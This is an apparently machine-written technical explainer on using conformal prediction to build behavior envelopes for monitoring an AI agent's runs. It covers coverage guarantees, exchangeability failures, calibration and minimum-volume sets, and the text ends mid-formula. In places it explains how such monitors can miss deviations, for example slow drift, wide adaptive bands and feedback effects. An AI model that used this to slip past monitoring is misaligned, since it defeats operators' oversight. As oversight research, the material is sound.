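# Distribution-free prediction envelopes for agent behavior when past and future data differ

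## What a behavior envelope is and what coverage can mean

A behavior envelope is a set of possible runs of an agent, computed from the agent's past runs, that should contain its next run with a stated probability. An agent is a program that works toward a goal through a series of actions, such as calls to software tools. An operator can compare each new run with the envelope and examine any that falls outside it. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for building such sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces its earliest form to work that Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published in 1998. The technique's guarantee needs no model of the agent and holds for any number of past runs. But it depends on a symmetry between past and future runs, called exchangeability, that agent data often lack.

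Suppose a company lets an agent edit its business records. An employee gives an instruction, such as merging duplicate supplier entries, and the agent carries it out in at most 50 steps, each a tool call. One complete run is an episode. The company has logged 199 episodes, and for each it tracks the cumulative number of records changed after every step. This sequence of counts is the episode's trajectory. In general, a trajectory can hold any states, actions or measured features from an episode.

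Trajectories vary for several reasons, and a formula in *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) separates them. It writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product:

P(τ) = w(x) · p₀(o₀ | x) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here w(x) is the probability that the agent receives task x, and p₀ is the distribution of its first observation. The policy π is the rule, usually random, by which the agent chooses action aₜ given hₜ, the history of what it has observed and done. E is the environment's response. A change in any of these factors can change the distribution of trajectories, so the company may see new behavior from an agent that nobody has modified.

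To build an envelope, the company first fits a predicted count mₜ for each step, using older runs outside the 199. It then gives each episode a nonconformity score, which measures how far the trajectory lies from the prediction. A simple score is the largest gap between the actual count and mₜ at any step. The company then chooses a threshold q, and the envelope consists of all trajectories that stay within q of the prediction at every step. If the prediction for step 20 is 40 records and q is 25, the envelope at that step runs from 15 to 65. A trajectory that leaves the envelope at any step is a breach, even if it later returns.

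### Exchangeability and the split conformal rule

Episodes are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, two variables take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables doesn't change their joint distribution, but they are dependent because after a 0, a 1 is three times as likely as another 0.

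Only whole episodes need to be exchangeable, so steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, and episodes may differ in length. Single steps are clearly not exchangeable, since a cumulative count can never be lower at step 30 than at step 10. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) makes the same distinction between episodes and steps for agents that follow written directions through buildings.

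Split conformal prediction fits the predictor on one part of the data and sets the threshold from ranked scores on another part, the calibration set. The user picks a miscoverage level α, the breach probability that he or she is willing to accept. With n calibration scores sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold is the score of rank

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 199 and α = 0.1 the rank is 180. If no two scores are equal, 19 of the logged episodes lie outside the resulting envelope.

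This works because exchangeability makes the next episode's score equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 200 when it is ranked with the 199 old scores, assuming there are no ties. If its rank is 180 or lower, at most 179 old scores lie below it, so the threshold, which is the 180th smallest old score, lies above it and the new trajectory is inside the envelope. If its rank is 181 or higher, at least 180 old scores lie below it, including the threshold, so the trajectory breaches the envelope. The probability of no breach is therefore 180/200, or exactly 90%. In general, it is k/(n+1), which is never below 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1).

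Ties can only raise the coverage. They matter in this example because counts are whole numbers, so two episodes can easily share a score. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the excess by the probability that the new score equals an old one. The proof does not depend on how good the predictions mₜ are, so a poor predictor has the same guarantee, but it produces large scores and therefore a wide envelope.

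The formula for k also sets a minimum number of episodes for each α. A score of rank k exists only if k is at most n, which requires n ≥ (1−α)/α. The company needs 9 episodes for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01, and 9,999 for α = 0.0001. With fewer episodes, the threshold is infinite by the convention in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020), so the envelope contains every trajectory. A better predictor narrows an envelope but does not lower this minimum. With 199 episodes, the smallest usable α is 0.5%. At that level the threshold is the largest score in the log, so a single odd episode determines the width of the whole envelope.

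### Kinds of coverage

The 90% in the proof is marginal coverage, the probability of no breach averaged over both the calibration data and the new episode. But in practice an operator calibrates once and then applies the same threshold for weeks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which studies robot policies that can ask for help, notes that reaching the target would in principle require a freshly sampled calibration set for each new test point.

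Training-conditional coverage is the coverage of the one envelope the company has. It depends on which 199 episodes entered the log, and the company cannot observe it directly. Let F(s) be the share of all future episodes with a score of at most s. The true coverage is then F at the threshold. If the scores are continuous and the episodes independent, applying F to the 199 scores gives 199 independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The true coverage is the 180th smallest of these draws, which follows a Beta(180, 20) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/201, so its standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points. About one company in twenty that follows this procedure will have a true breach rate of nearly 14% or more. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many episodes.

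A company that finds this too loose can use a higher rank. With 199 episodes, rank 187 is the lowest that gives 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 90%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a cruder bound that needs no Beta tables. With probability at least 1−δ, the true breach rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 199 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is 18.7%, which is valid but higher than necessary. Both results assume independent episodes from a single distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough, because the sample quantiles of scores that are only exchangeable may not converge to the true ones.

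Simultaneous coverage means that a band contains every step of a trajectory. A band that covers each step separately with 90% probability gives a much weaker guarantee. If the 50 steps were independent, it would contain the whole trajectory only 0.5% of the time. Cumulative counts are strongly dependent, so the real figure would be higher, but step-by-step calibration can't show by how much. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar counterexample for confidence estimates, in which calibration at every step does not carry over to the trajectory. Scoring each episode by its largest gap avoids this problem, because a bound on the largest gap also bounds all the others. Feliren and colleagues tested a score of this kind on navigation agents. Over 300 random splits of exchangeable episodes, average whole-trajectory coverage stayed within 0.17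 percentage points of the target.

Whether an operator can detect a failure also depends on what is being predicted. The sets in the navigation study should contain the correct action at each step, so an operator who does not know the correct action cannot tell whether a set has failed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes the same problem with its own trajectory miscoverage rate, which depends on labels that are unavailable while the agent runs. A behavior envelope predicts what the agent will do, right or wrong, so the company can count every breach from the log.

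Long-run coverage is the fraction of past predictions that contained the trajectory, and it is the target of methods that adjust the envelope after every outcome. Because it is an average over time, it does not guarantee coverage in the next episode. For example, an operator who repeatedly issued nine envelopes containing every possible trajectory and then one containing none would have 90% long-run coverage.

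Input-conditional coverage is the probability of no breach given a particular instruction. Suppose that 90% of instructions ask for small corrections and 10% for bulk merges. An envelope that contains every correction and no merge has 90% marginal coverage but is useless for merges. Barber and colleagues describe the same problem at a doctor's office, where predictions with 95% marginal coverage could fail for every patient under 25 if they held for enough older patients. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes it for language models, where easy prompts may receive too much coverage and hard prompts too little. Vovk measured such a gap on a collection of email and spam, using prediction sets designed for a 5% error rate. Averaged over eight runs, the error rate was 2.9% for messages with many dollar signs and 6.7% for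 the rest.

### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

When inputs are continuous, only useless envelopes can guarantee 90% coverage on every instruction, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* the same year. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which carries over to the record-editing agent as follows.

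If a method has 90% coverage on every instruction, whatever the distribution of episodes, then its envelope for any instruction x with zero probability must include any given trajectory y with probability at least 0.9, even if y changes 40,000 records at the first step. Any single value of a continuous input has zero probability. The proof uses a second world that matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, an episode consists of exactly x followed by y. In that world x always leads to y, so the envelope for x must include y with probability at least 0.9. But the method uses only the log, and 199 episodes from the second world contain the planted one with probability at most 199ε, which is about 0.0002 when ε is one in a million. The two worlds therefore produce nearly the same logs, so in the real world the envelope for x must include y with probability at least 0.9 − 199ε.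 Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 0.9.

So every possible trajectory belongs to the envelope for x with probability at least 0.9. For a numerical outcome without an upper limit, the envelope has infinite size at least 90% of the time. An operator could match this without any data by randomly returning the set of all trajectories 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. A method that is valid for all distributions cannot give narrow envelopes even when the distribution is smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply to written instructions, because they are discrete. But the same argument gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 199p for an instruction with probability p, and most free-text instructions are rare enough that this bound is close to 0.9.

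Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, which is coverage on every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs, without naming the subgroups in advance. Simply running the marginal method at level αδ instead of α meets this requirement, and they proved that no method can achieve a substantially smaller expected width. For the company, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 would mean a marginal level of 1%, which puts the threshold at rank 198 of 199. With δ = 0.01 the level is 0.1%, and 199 episodes are too few to give a finite threshold.

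The rank argument still holds within groups that are fixed in advance. If the company labels each instruction as a correction or a merge before it looks at the scores, it can calibrate each group separately. In Vovk's experiment, separate calibration changed the error rate from 9.1% to 5.2% for spam and from 3.6% to 5.1% for ordinary email. Lei and Wasserman call the corresponding property for small regions of the input space local validity. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* uses a later relaxation from Gibbs and colleagues, which replaces separate groups with a chosen finite set of input features. Grouping leaves less data for calibrating each threshold. If only 19 of the 199 episodes are merges, the threshold for merges is the second-largest of 19 scores, and the standard deviation of its true coverage is about 6.5 percentage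 points. Vovk advises against typical groups of fewer than about 100.

### Typical behavior and safe behavior

Coverage measures how often an agent behaves as it has before, not whether that behavior is acceptable. If the agent wrongly overwrote a few audit fields in most of the 199 episodes, a run that does so again will probably lie well inside the envelope. A large merge may fall outside it, even if a manager requested and checked the merge. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) uses the similar term "behavioral envelope" differently, for the limits that governing standards place on an agent's execution. Somebody has to write the rules that set those limits, which can't be derived from logged episodes, however many there are.

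Coverage also doesn't measure how bad a breach is. The split conformal rule uses only ranks, so if the 19 highest scores in the log were a thousand times larger, the threshold would be the same. An agent with a breach rate of 10% might change one record too many when it breaches, or it might empty the database. If the feature is a count of changed records, it leaves out which records changed and what they now contain, so an episode with an ordinary count can still do serious damage.

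### How agent data break exchangeability

Agent data can fail to be exchangeable when episodes depend on earlier ones, even if the long-run distribution stays the same. Suppose an import fails and the next six episodes clean up after it. High counts then come in clusters, and an episode that follows a breach is more likely to breach than other episodes are. The order of the episodes therefore carries information, which exchangeability rules out.

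Drift is a change over time in the distribution of trajectories, whatever its cause. For example, staff may ask for many more bulk merges at the end of the financial year. The task probabilities w(x) then shift while the policy stays the same, and a threshold calibrated in the quiet months becomes too low. Coverage can also fall when the location changes. Feliren and colleagues observed lower whole-trajectory coverage when they calibrated on episodes from one set of buildings and tested in buildings the agents had not seen.

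Feedback is a change caused by the agent's actions or by the use of the envelope itself. Suppose the company halts every episode that breaches the envelope and asks the employee for an explanation. Employees soon learn to split a large merge into several small ones. Counts per episode fall, and the 199 logged episodes no longer reflect how employees work.

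## Calibrating an envelope on separate episodes

If the company's tasks always come from the same source and no episode affects a later one, its episodes are exchangeable and the exact guarantee holds. The simplest score is the largest gap between the actual count and the prediction mₜ, but it treats all steps alike, even though some are harder to predict.

To correct for this, the company can divide each gap by a scale sₜ, which is the usual size of the forecast error at that step in its older runs. The score becomes the largest scaled error,

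R = maxₜ |yₜ − mₜ| / sₜ

where yₜ is the actual count. For α = 0.1, the threshold q is still the 180th smallest of the 199 scores, but the band now runs from mₜ − q·sₜ to mₜ + q·sₜ at each step. The forecaster that produces mₜ can be a neural network or a simple average, and it may use the text of the instruction.

An operator who tracks several features, such as changed records and failed tool calls, can take the maximum over features as well as steps. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data*, tested this on simulated pairs of curves with a 90% target, using calibration sets of 9, 99 and 999 pairs and repeating each setting 5,000 times. Coverage stayed between 89.3% and 90.7%, even when the forecasting model lacked a relevant variable or had the wrong form. When they calibrated a separate 90% band for each curve and joined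 the two, coverage fell to about 81% for curves with independent errors.

### One threshold or one per step

The older approach, the Bonferroni correction, calibrates each of the T steps separately at level α/T. By the union bound, the probability of at least one breach is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, so it is at most α. This holds however the steps depend on one another, but the approach needs far more episodes.

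To illustrate the difference, the table gives the absolute forecast errors, in records, of nine calibration episodes with three steps each. The scales from older runs are 2, 5 and 10 records.

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Largest scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 1.1 |
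| 7 | 1 | 7 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 1.3 |

For α = 0.2, the maximum score uses rank ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 2.0, so the band extends 4, 10 and 20 records to either side of the forecast. Only episode 8 lies outside it, because of its error at step 1. The Bonferroni correction calibrates each step at level 0.2/3, which requires rank ⌈10 × 0.933⌉ = 10. There are only nine episodes, so the band is infinite at every step. Calibrating each step at level 0.2 without correction would give thresholds of 3, 7 and 15 records, and three of the nine episodes would fall outside the band.

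Bonferroni needs at least T/α − 1 episodes for a finite band. For 50 steps at α = 0.1, it needs 499, while the maximum score needs 9. The company's 199 episodes are therefore too few for Bonferroni. Even with 499, the threshold at each step would be the largest error logged at that step.

More data does not remove the second drawback, excess width. An agent that is far off its forecast at one step is usually far off at the next, so breaches at different steps tend to happen in the same episodes. The union bound counts such an episode once for each breach. If errors at the 50 steps were independent, the bound would add little width, since calibrating each step to a 0.2% breach rate would give 90.5% coverage, close to the 90% that the bound guarantees.

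Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, measured the excess coverage in two simulations with a 95% target. For pedestrians' positions over 20 steps, average coverage in 100 random splits was 95.6% with a scaled maximum score and 99.5% with the union bound. For the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps, it was 95.3% and 99.3%. The maximum score gave smaller regions in both simulations. The reduction was larger for pedestrians, which the researchers attribute to the longer tails of those errors. With 20 steps, the union bound depends on the 99.75% quantile at each step, which is far above the 95% quantile in a long-tailed distribution.

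Forecasts made separately for each step, like step-by-step calibration, do not show how much breaches at different steps overlap. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove that infinitely many joint distributions can share the same distribution at every step. They found that two-thirds of recent general-purpose forecasting models produce only a single value or a distribution for each step. A model that generates whole sample trajectories represents the overlap, and an operator could draw a band around 90% of its samples. But that band has 90% coverage only if the model is correct, so they advise checking it on held-out data and using conformal calibration where a formal guarantee is needed.

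### Choosing the scale for each step

Any positive scales give valid coverage, provided that the company fixes them before it looks at the calibration episodes. The scales determine where the band is narrow. Without scaling, the threshold in the table would be 15 records at every step. That is tighter than the scaled band at step 3 but too wide to be useful at step 1, where no logged error exceeded 5. Forecast errors usually grow with time, so the late steps determine the width of an unscaled band at every step.

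Diquigiovanni and colleagues compared three scales: a constant, the standard deviation of the errors at each point in time, and the largest error at each point among the training curves left after discarding roughly the most extreme tenth. The table gives the median size of the resulting bands with 101 training and 99 calibration curves. Sizes are comparable only within a row.

| Simulated errors | Constant | Standard deviation | Trimmed maximum |
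|---|---|---|---|
| Same variability throughout | 8.66 | 8.84 | 9.32 |
| Less variability in the middle | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| Less in the middle, with about 5% outliers | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.151 |

With only 11 training curves, the constant scale gave the smallest bands in all three cases because the other scales were too noisy. A single odd run can also distort the other scales. In data on bicycle sharing in Milan, the training set included one weekday with unusually few morning arrivals, so the standard-deviation scale made the morning part of the band very wide. A company with few older runs should therefore start with a constant or very simple scale.

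Cleaveland and colleagues instead choose the scales by optimization. They give each step a weight, the inverse of its scale, and require the weights to sum to one. They then find the weights that give the lowest threshold on a set of trajectories reserved for this purpose. This is equivalent to minimizing the harmonic mean of the band's half-widths. The harmonic mean depends most on the narrowest steps, so the resulting band may not have the smallest average width.

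Reserving trajectories for the weights leaves fewer for the threshold. The pedestrian experiment used 50 trajectories for the weights and 596 for the threshold. In the F-16 experiment, the researchers increased the number used for the weights from 100 to 400, out of 1,000. The bands became slightly narrower, but the standard deviation of coverage between trials rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

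Computing the scales from the calibration episodes themselves would save data but break the guarantee. The calibration episodes would influence the scales and the new episode would not, so its score would no longer be exchangeable with theirs. For example, suppose each scale is the largest calibration error at that step, and errors at the 50 steps are independent. At every step, one calibration episode then has a scaled error of exactly 1, and none has a larger one. About 44 of the 199 episodes therefore have a score of 1, so the 180th smallest score is also 1. The band then reaches only as far as the largest calibration error at each step. A new episode stays within it with probability 199/200 per step, so coverage over 50 steps is 78% instead of 90%.

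*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) also scales by the largest error at each step, but takes it from the training set, which is valid. If the forecaster has memorized its training data, these errors will be misleadingly small, which can give the band a poor shape but doesn't affect coverage.

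Another option is to choose among a few scales on the calibration set and then raise the threshold to correct for that choice. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) describes such a correction for choosing a tuning parameter. With ten candidates, 199 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, it raises the threshold from the 180th smallest calibration score to the 193rd.

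### Easy and hard episodes

Fixed scales give every episode a band of the same width. If the company can tell routine corrections from bulk merges in advance, it can calibrate them separately. Often it can't, because an instruction that looks routine may lead to a long and erratic run. Zhou and colleagues use the early steps of each trajectory to adjust the width of the band at later steps.

Their method starts with a rule that widens the next step's interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. On its own, this rule gives only long-run coverage, so they run it on every calibration trajectory and score each one by how much the band would have to expand to contain all of it. The score at the usual rank is the margin added to a new trajectory's band. In their main version, the margin is proportional to the band's current width, so harder trajectories get a larger one. Because the procedure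 treats calibration and new trajectories alike, it preserves the exact guarantee for the trajectory as a whole.

The simulated test of the method used series of 100 steps, and one series in ten had ten times the noise variance of the others. Each trial used 1,500 series for training and 500 for calibration, and half of the calibration series were used to choose how fast the width adjusts. The target coverage was 90%, and the data had a total range of 2.

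| Method | Average width | Coverage, all | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive band | 0.163 | 89.9% | 92.6% | 65.6% |
| Maximum score with fixed scales | 0.308 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| Union bound | 2.000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The fixed-scale band met its target almost entirely by covering easy series. The adaptive band was about half as wide and covered most of the hard series, but still well under 90% of them. The union bound was useless here because it requires 999 calibration series for 100 steps at α = 0.1.

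The adaptive band's advantage depends on having enough steps to learn from, so the method suits long agent runs better than short ones. With 5 steps, it covered only 13.6% of hard series, compared with 6.7% for fixed scales, and the two were almost equally wide. An agent that behaves erratically early in an episode also gets a wider band for the rest of it, so later misbehavior is less likely to cause a breach. An operator who wants to catch erratic runs may therefore prefer fixed scales.

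### Bands drawn before and during an episode

A one-shot band forecasts the whole episode before it begins, so an operator can review it before starting the agent. An updated band uses what the agent has done so far to predict what comes next, which usually makes it narrower, but it can miss slow deviations. If the record-editing agent changes three more records than expected at every step, it ends 150 records above the original forecast, but a forecaster that starts again from the latest count is off by only three each time.

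Research on robot motion uses both types. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that must cross an area without hitting pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will go, and calibration sets the radius of a region around each predicted position. The robot plans a path that stays at least this radius plus a safety distance away from the predicted positions. As long as the pedestrians stay within their regions, the robot keeps its safety distance from them. The probability of a safe run is therefore at least the coverage of the regions, provided the planner can always find such a path. The proof assumes that pedestrians do not react to the robot, since a reaction would be a form of feedback.

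The researchers used the union bound with a 95% target. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 20 steps and 2,000 calibration trajectories, the one-shot regions contained 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), so they were larger than necessary. Updating the predictions at each step reduced the average value of the cost function for the robot's path from 414 to 367. In a second simulation, a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. This is encouraging for the planner, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers calibrated for only 30 of the 60 steps, used the smallest radius found at any time for each prediction distance, and let the planner relax its safety constraints.

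Lindemann and colleagues prove one guarantee for the one-shot regions and another for predictions one step ahead, but they do not prove that both sets of regions hold together with 95% probability. Stamouli and colleagues prove a joint guarantee by taking one maximum over every pair of a forecast time and a later target step. A 50-step episode has 1,275 such pairs. Covering them all at α = 0.1 would require 12,749 episodes with the union bound, but still only 9 with the maximum score. The guarantee then covers all regions at once, so an operator may combine them freely. In the example of the slowly deviating agent, the operator could use the one-shot band to detect the 150 extra records and the updated band to detect sudden jumps.

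With 610 calibration trajectories and a 90% target, the regions of Stamouli and colleagues contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for the earlier method. Their regions were also visibly smaller in the one run they show in detail, and in that run the earlier planner found no feasible path at the second step. Coverage of 97.3% is surprisingly high, because a maximum score without ties should give almost exactly 90% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from chance differences between calibration and test sets. The test trajectories may have been easier than the calibration ones, which would mean that the two sets were not exchangeable.

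### Episodes of unequal length

All these experiments used trajectories of a fixed length, but an agent stops when it finishes its task. The guarantee still holds if the company takes the maximum over the steps in each episode.

However, longer episodes have more chances to breach. Suppose 80% of episodes have 10 steps and 20% have 50, with the same small and independent breach probability at every step. An envelope with 90% coverage overall would cover about 94% of the short episodes and 74% of the long ones. The company can't set separate thresholds by final length, because it doesn't know the length while the agent is running. It can group episodes by the length predicted from the instruction, or use larger scales for later steps. If few older runs reach step 50, the scales there will be unreliable.

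The log must also include the same kinds of episodes the company will monitor. If the company deletes runs that crashed or timed out, the remaining scores will probably be too low, and new runs will breach the envelope more often than its guarantee allows. For the same reason, the company needs a rule for runs that exceed the 50-step limit, such as counting each one as a breach with an infinite score.

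### Episodes that share a user, a task or a memory

Episodes from the same employee tend to resemble one another, which matters when the agent begins to work for somebody new. It does no harm if every episode, old or new, comes from an employee drawn at random from the same fixed staff. In an extreme case, the 199 episodes come from five employees, about 40 from each, and each employee's episodes all have the same score, so the log contains only five independent pieces of evidence about new employees. The 180th smallest score then belongs to the employee with the highest score. The score of a sixth employee from the same population exceeds it with probability 1/6, so the breach rate is 16.7% instead of 10%.

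To restore the guarantee for new employees, the company can treat the employee as the unit and draw one episode at random from each. At α = 0.1, it then needs episodes from at least nine employees. The same reasoning applies to tasks. 100 runs of one nightly job provide little evidence about a job the agent has never done. Retries of a failed task can also fill the log with near-copies.

New employees or tasks may also be harder than the old ones, and collecting more data from the old ones does not correct for that. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by keeping hard series at 10% of the training and calibration sets while increasing their share of the test set. When half the test series were hard, coverage fell to 79.5% for the adaptive band and 53.0% for the fixed-scale band. When 90% were hard, coverage was 69.2% for the adaptive band and 15.2% for the fixed-scale band. The adaptive band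 lost less coverage because its average width grew from 0.21 to 0.50 as the share of hard series rose from 20% to 90%, while the fixed-scale band's width stayed at about 0.3.

Shared memory causes a different problem because it makes the order of episodes matter. An agent that saves notes for later runs may discover a bulk-editing tool in episode 120 and use it from then on. The database can also act as memory, since duplicates that the agent merges in one episode are gone in the next. The company can avoid both effects by starting every calibration episode from the same copy of the notes and the database. The guarantee then applies to new episodes that start from that copy, and the company has to recalibrate when it adopts a new copy.

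Some agents, such as one that watches a server around the clock, never start afresh. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, November 2026) constructs a joint prediction set for the next several steps from one continuous record. He and Yang assume the record is stationary, meaning its statistical behavior doesn't change over time. They divide the squared error at each forecast distance by its recent average and use the mean of these ratios as the score. To set the threshold, they give more weight to past scores from conditions similar to the present ones. Coverage is approximate, and their bounds on the coverage error vary with how strongly the record depends on its past and how much the scored windows overlap. In simulations and on hourly data from a wind farm and a bicycle-sharing system, their methods gave more even coverage across conditions, with competitive widths.

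A mean is less sensitive to a single bad step than a maximum. With 50 steps and a threshold of 1, a trajectory could stay inside the set even if one step's error were √50 (about seven) times its usual size, provided the other 49 forecasts were perfect. The maximum is therefore the better choice for an operator who worries about one sudden burst of edits.

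## Making the envelope as small as possible

An envelope that contains every possible trajectory has perfect coverage but is useless for detecting unusual behavior. Any score that treats old and new episodes alike gives valid marginal coverage, so the company can choose the score that produces the smallest envelope. The less an envelope contains beyond the agent's usual behavior, the more likely an unusual run is to fall outside it.

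The ideal is the minimum-volume set, the smallest set that holds a given share of the probability. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define it in terms equivalent to

G* = arg min { μ(G) : P(G) ≥ 1 − α }

where P is the distribution of trajectories. The reference measure μ is the chosen way of measuring size. It could be the number of values in a set of counts, or the length, area or volume of a set of continuous features.

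### Why the smallest set follows the density

Suppose the company tracks only the total number of records changed in an episode. Corrections usually change one to three records, and merges usually change eight to ten.

| Records changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 21% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 21% | 15% |

The smallest set with at least 90% coverage has two pieces, 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, which cover 92%. The five most likely values cover only 82%. A single interval would need all ten values, because dropping either 1 or 10 lowers coverage to 85%. That interval would include 4 to 7, so the company would not notice an episode that changed five records, even though that is unusual for either kind of task.

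An exchange argument shows why the smallest set with a given coverage always consists of the most likely values. For continuous features, these are the values with the highest density, or probability per unit of volume. Suppose an envelope includes a region where the density is at most a and excludes a region where it is at least b, with b larger than a. Suppose we then remove a piece with a small probability ε from the included region and add a piece with the same probability from the excluded region. The removed piece has a volume of at least ε/a and the added piece at most ε/b, so the envelope shrinks while its coverage stays the same. No such swap is possible in a minimum-volume set, so it must contain all points with a density above some threshold t and none below it, which makes it a density level set. If many points have a density of exactly t, there can be several smallest sets.

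For whole trajectories, the two pieces become two bands, one around a typical correction and one around a typical merge. A single band wide enough for both would also contain everything in between.

### Learning the set from a log

The company doesn't know P, so it has to choose a set using its log. Scott and Nowak fix a class of candidate sets in advance and select the smallest one that contains at least a share 1−α−φ of the logged episodes. The tolerance φ must be large enough that, with probability 1−δ, every candidate's share of the logged episodes is within φ of its true probability.

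The guarantee then takes two steps. The best candidate with true coverage 1−α has a logged share of at least 1−α−φ, so it is among the options, and the selected set cannot be larger. The selected set's true coverage is within φ of its logged share, so it is at least 1−α−2φ. For N candidates and n independent episodes, a sufficient tolerance is

φ = √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The tolerance grows with the richness of the class. With 199 episodes, δ = 0.05 and a target of 90%, choosing among 100 candidates guarantees only 61% coverage, and choosing among a million guarantees 48%. For infinite classes, Scott and Nowak replace ln N with a term based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the sets can separate in every possible way. Even for intervals on a line, which have a VC dimension of only 2, the tolerance exceeds 1 at 199 episodes, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing the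 tolerance to 0.05 takes about 395,000 episodes.

If coverage matters more than size, the company can add the tolerance instead of subtracting it. With 6,636 episodes and 100 candidates, the tolerance φ is 0.025, so the company would select the smallest candidate that contains 92.5% of the log. With 95% confidence, that candidate has at least 90% true coverage and is no larger than the smallest candidate with 95% true coverage.

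A small class has a small tolerance but may contain no good set. A single interval, for instance, cannot match the two pieces in the example. Yet the class must be restricted somehow. *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no distribution-free method can achieve minimum volume except in a trivial sense. Suppose all the probability lies on millions of tiny intervals scattered evenly over a range, with a negligible total length. A log of 199 episodes would look like one from a smooth distribution, so no method could find the intervals, and in practice any method would have to cover about 90% of the range. The paper therefore compares its sets only with others from a class of finite VC dimension. For unions of k intervals, it finds a nearly smallest set by dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining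 solutions to smaller ones.

### Recalibrating the learned set

Held-out episodes can restore exact marginal coverage without any tolerance. The company learns a shape from one part of its data and turns it into a score, such as the factor by which the shape must expand to include a trajectory. It then sets the threshold at the usual rank among the scores of the held-out calibration episodes. The coverage guarantee holds even if the learned shape is poor, but calibration does not make the envelope as small as possible.

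In the example, suppose the company has learned that counts cluster around 2 and 9, and scores each episode by its distance from the nearer of the two. With 199 calibration episodes, the threshold is 1 about 83% of the time, which gives the six-value set. Otherwise it is almost always 2, which adds the values 4 and 7. If the company instead scores episodes by their distance from the mean, 5.5, the envelope will practically always contain all ten values. Both scores have valid coverage. Recalibration sets how far down a ranking of possible trajectories the envelope extends, but doesn't change the ranking.

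Once the ranking is fixed, calibration is nearly optimal. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, point out that the split conformal rule selects the shortest interval around a given prediction that contains slightly more than a fraction 1−α of the calibration data. Their bound on the excess length implies, with 95% confidence, that a 90% interval calibrated on 1,000 independent episodes is no longer than the ideal interval with 94.4% coverage. With 200 episodes, their bound gives no limit on the length. The Beta distribution of the true coverage gives a tighter bound, which implies with 95% confidence that an interval calibrated on 199 episodes is no longer than the ideal one with about 93% coverage.

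A poor choice of prediction can widen the envelope much more. Le Bars and Humbert show that the usual choice, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error, generally doesn't give the shortest intervals. Suppose that 90% of episodes change between 0 and 10 records, evenly spread, and the other 10% change 100. The mean is 14.5, and a symmetric interval around it must run from 0 to 29 to cover 90% of episodes. An interval centered at 5 only needs to run from 0 to 10. Their method, EffOrt, therefore chooses the prediction to minimize the 90% quantile of the absolute error. Their analysis also suggests using more of the data to learn the prediction than to calibrate it.

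### Coverage error and excess mass

Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, splits the excess volume of any envelope C over the smallest one, C*, into two terms:

volume(C) − volume(C*) = (coverage(C) − (1−α)) / t + excess mass

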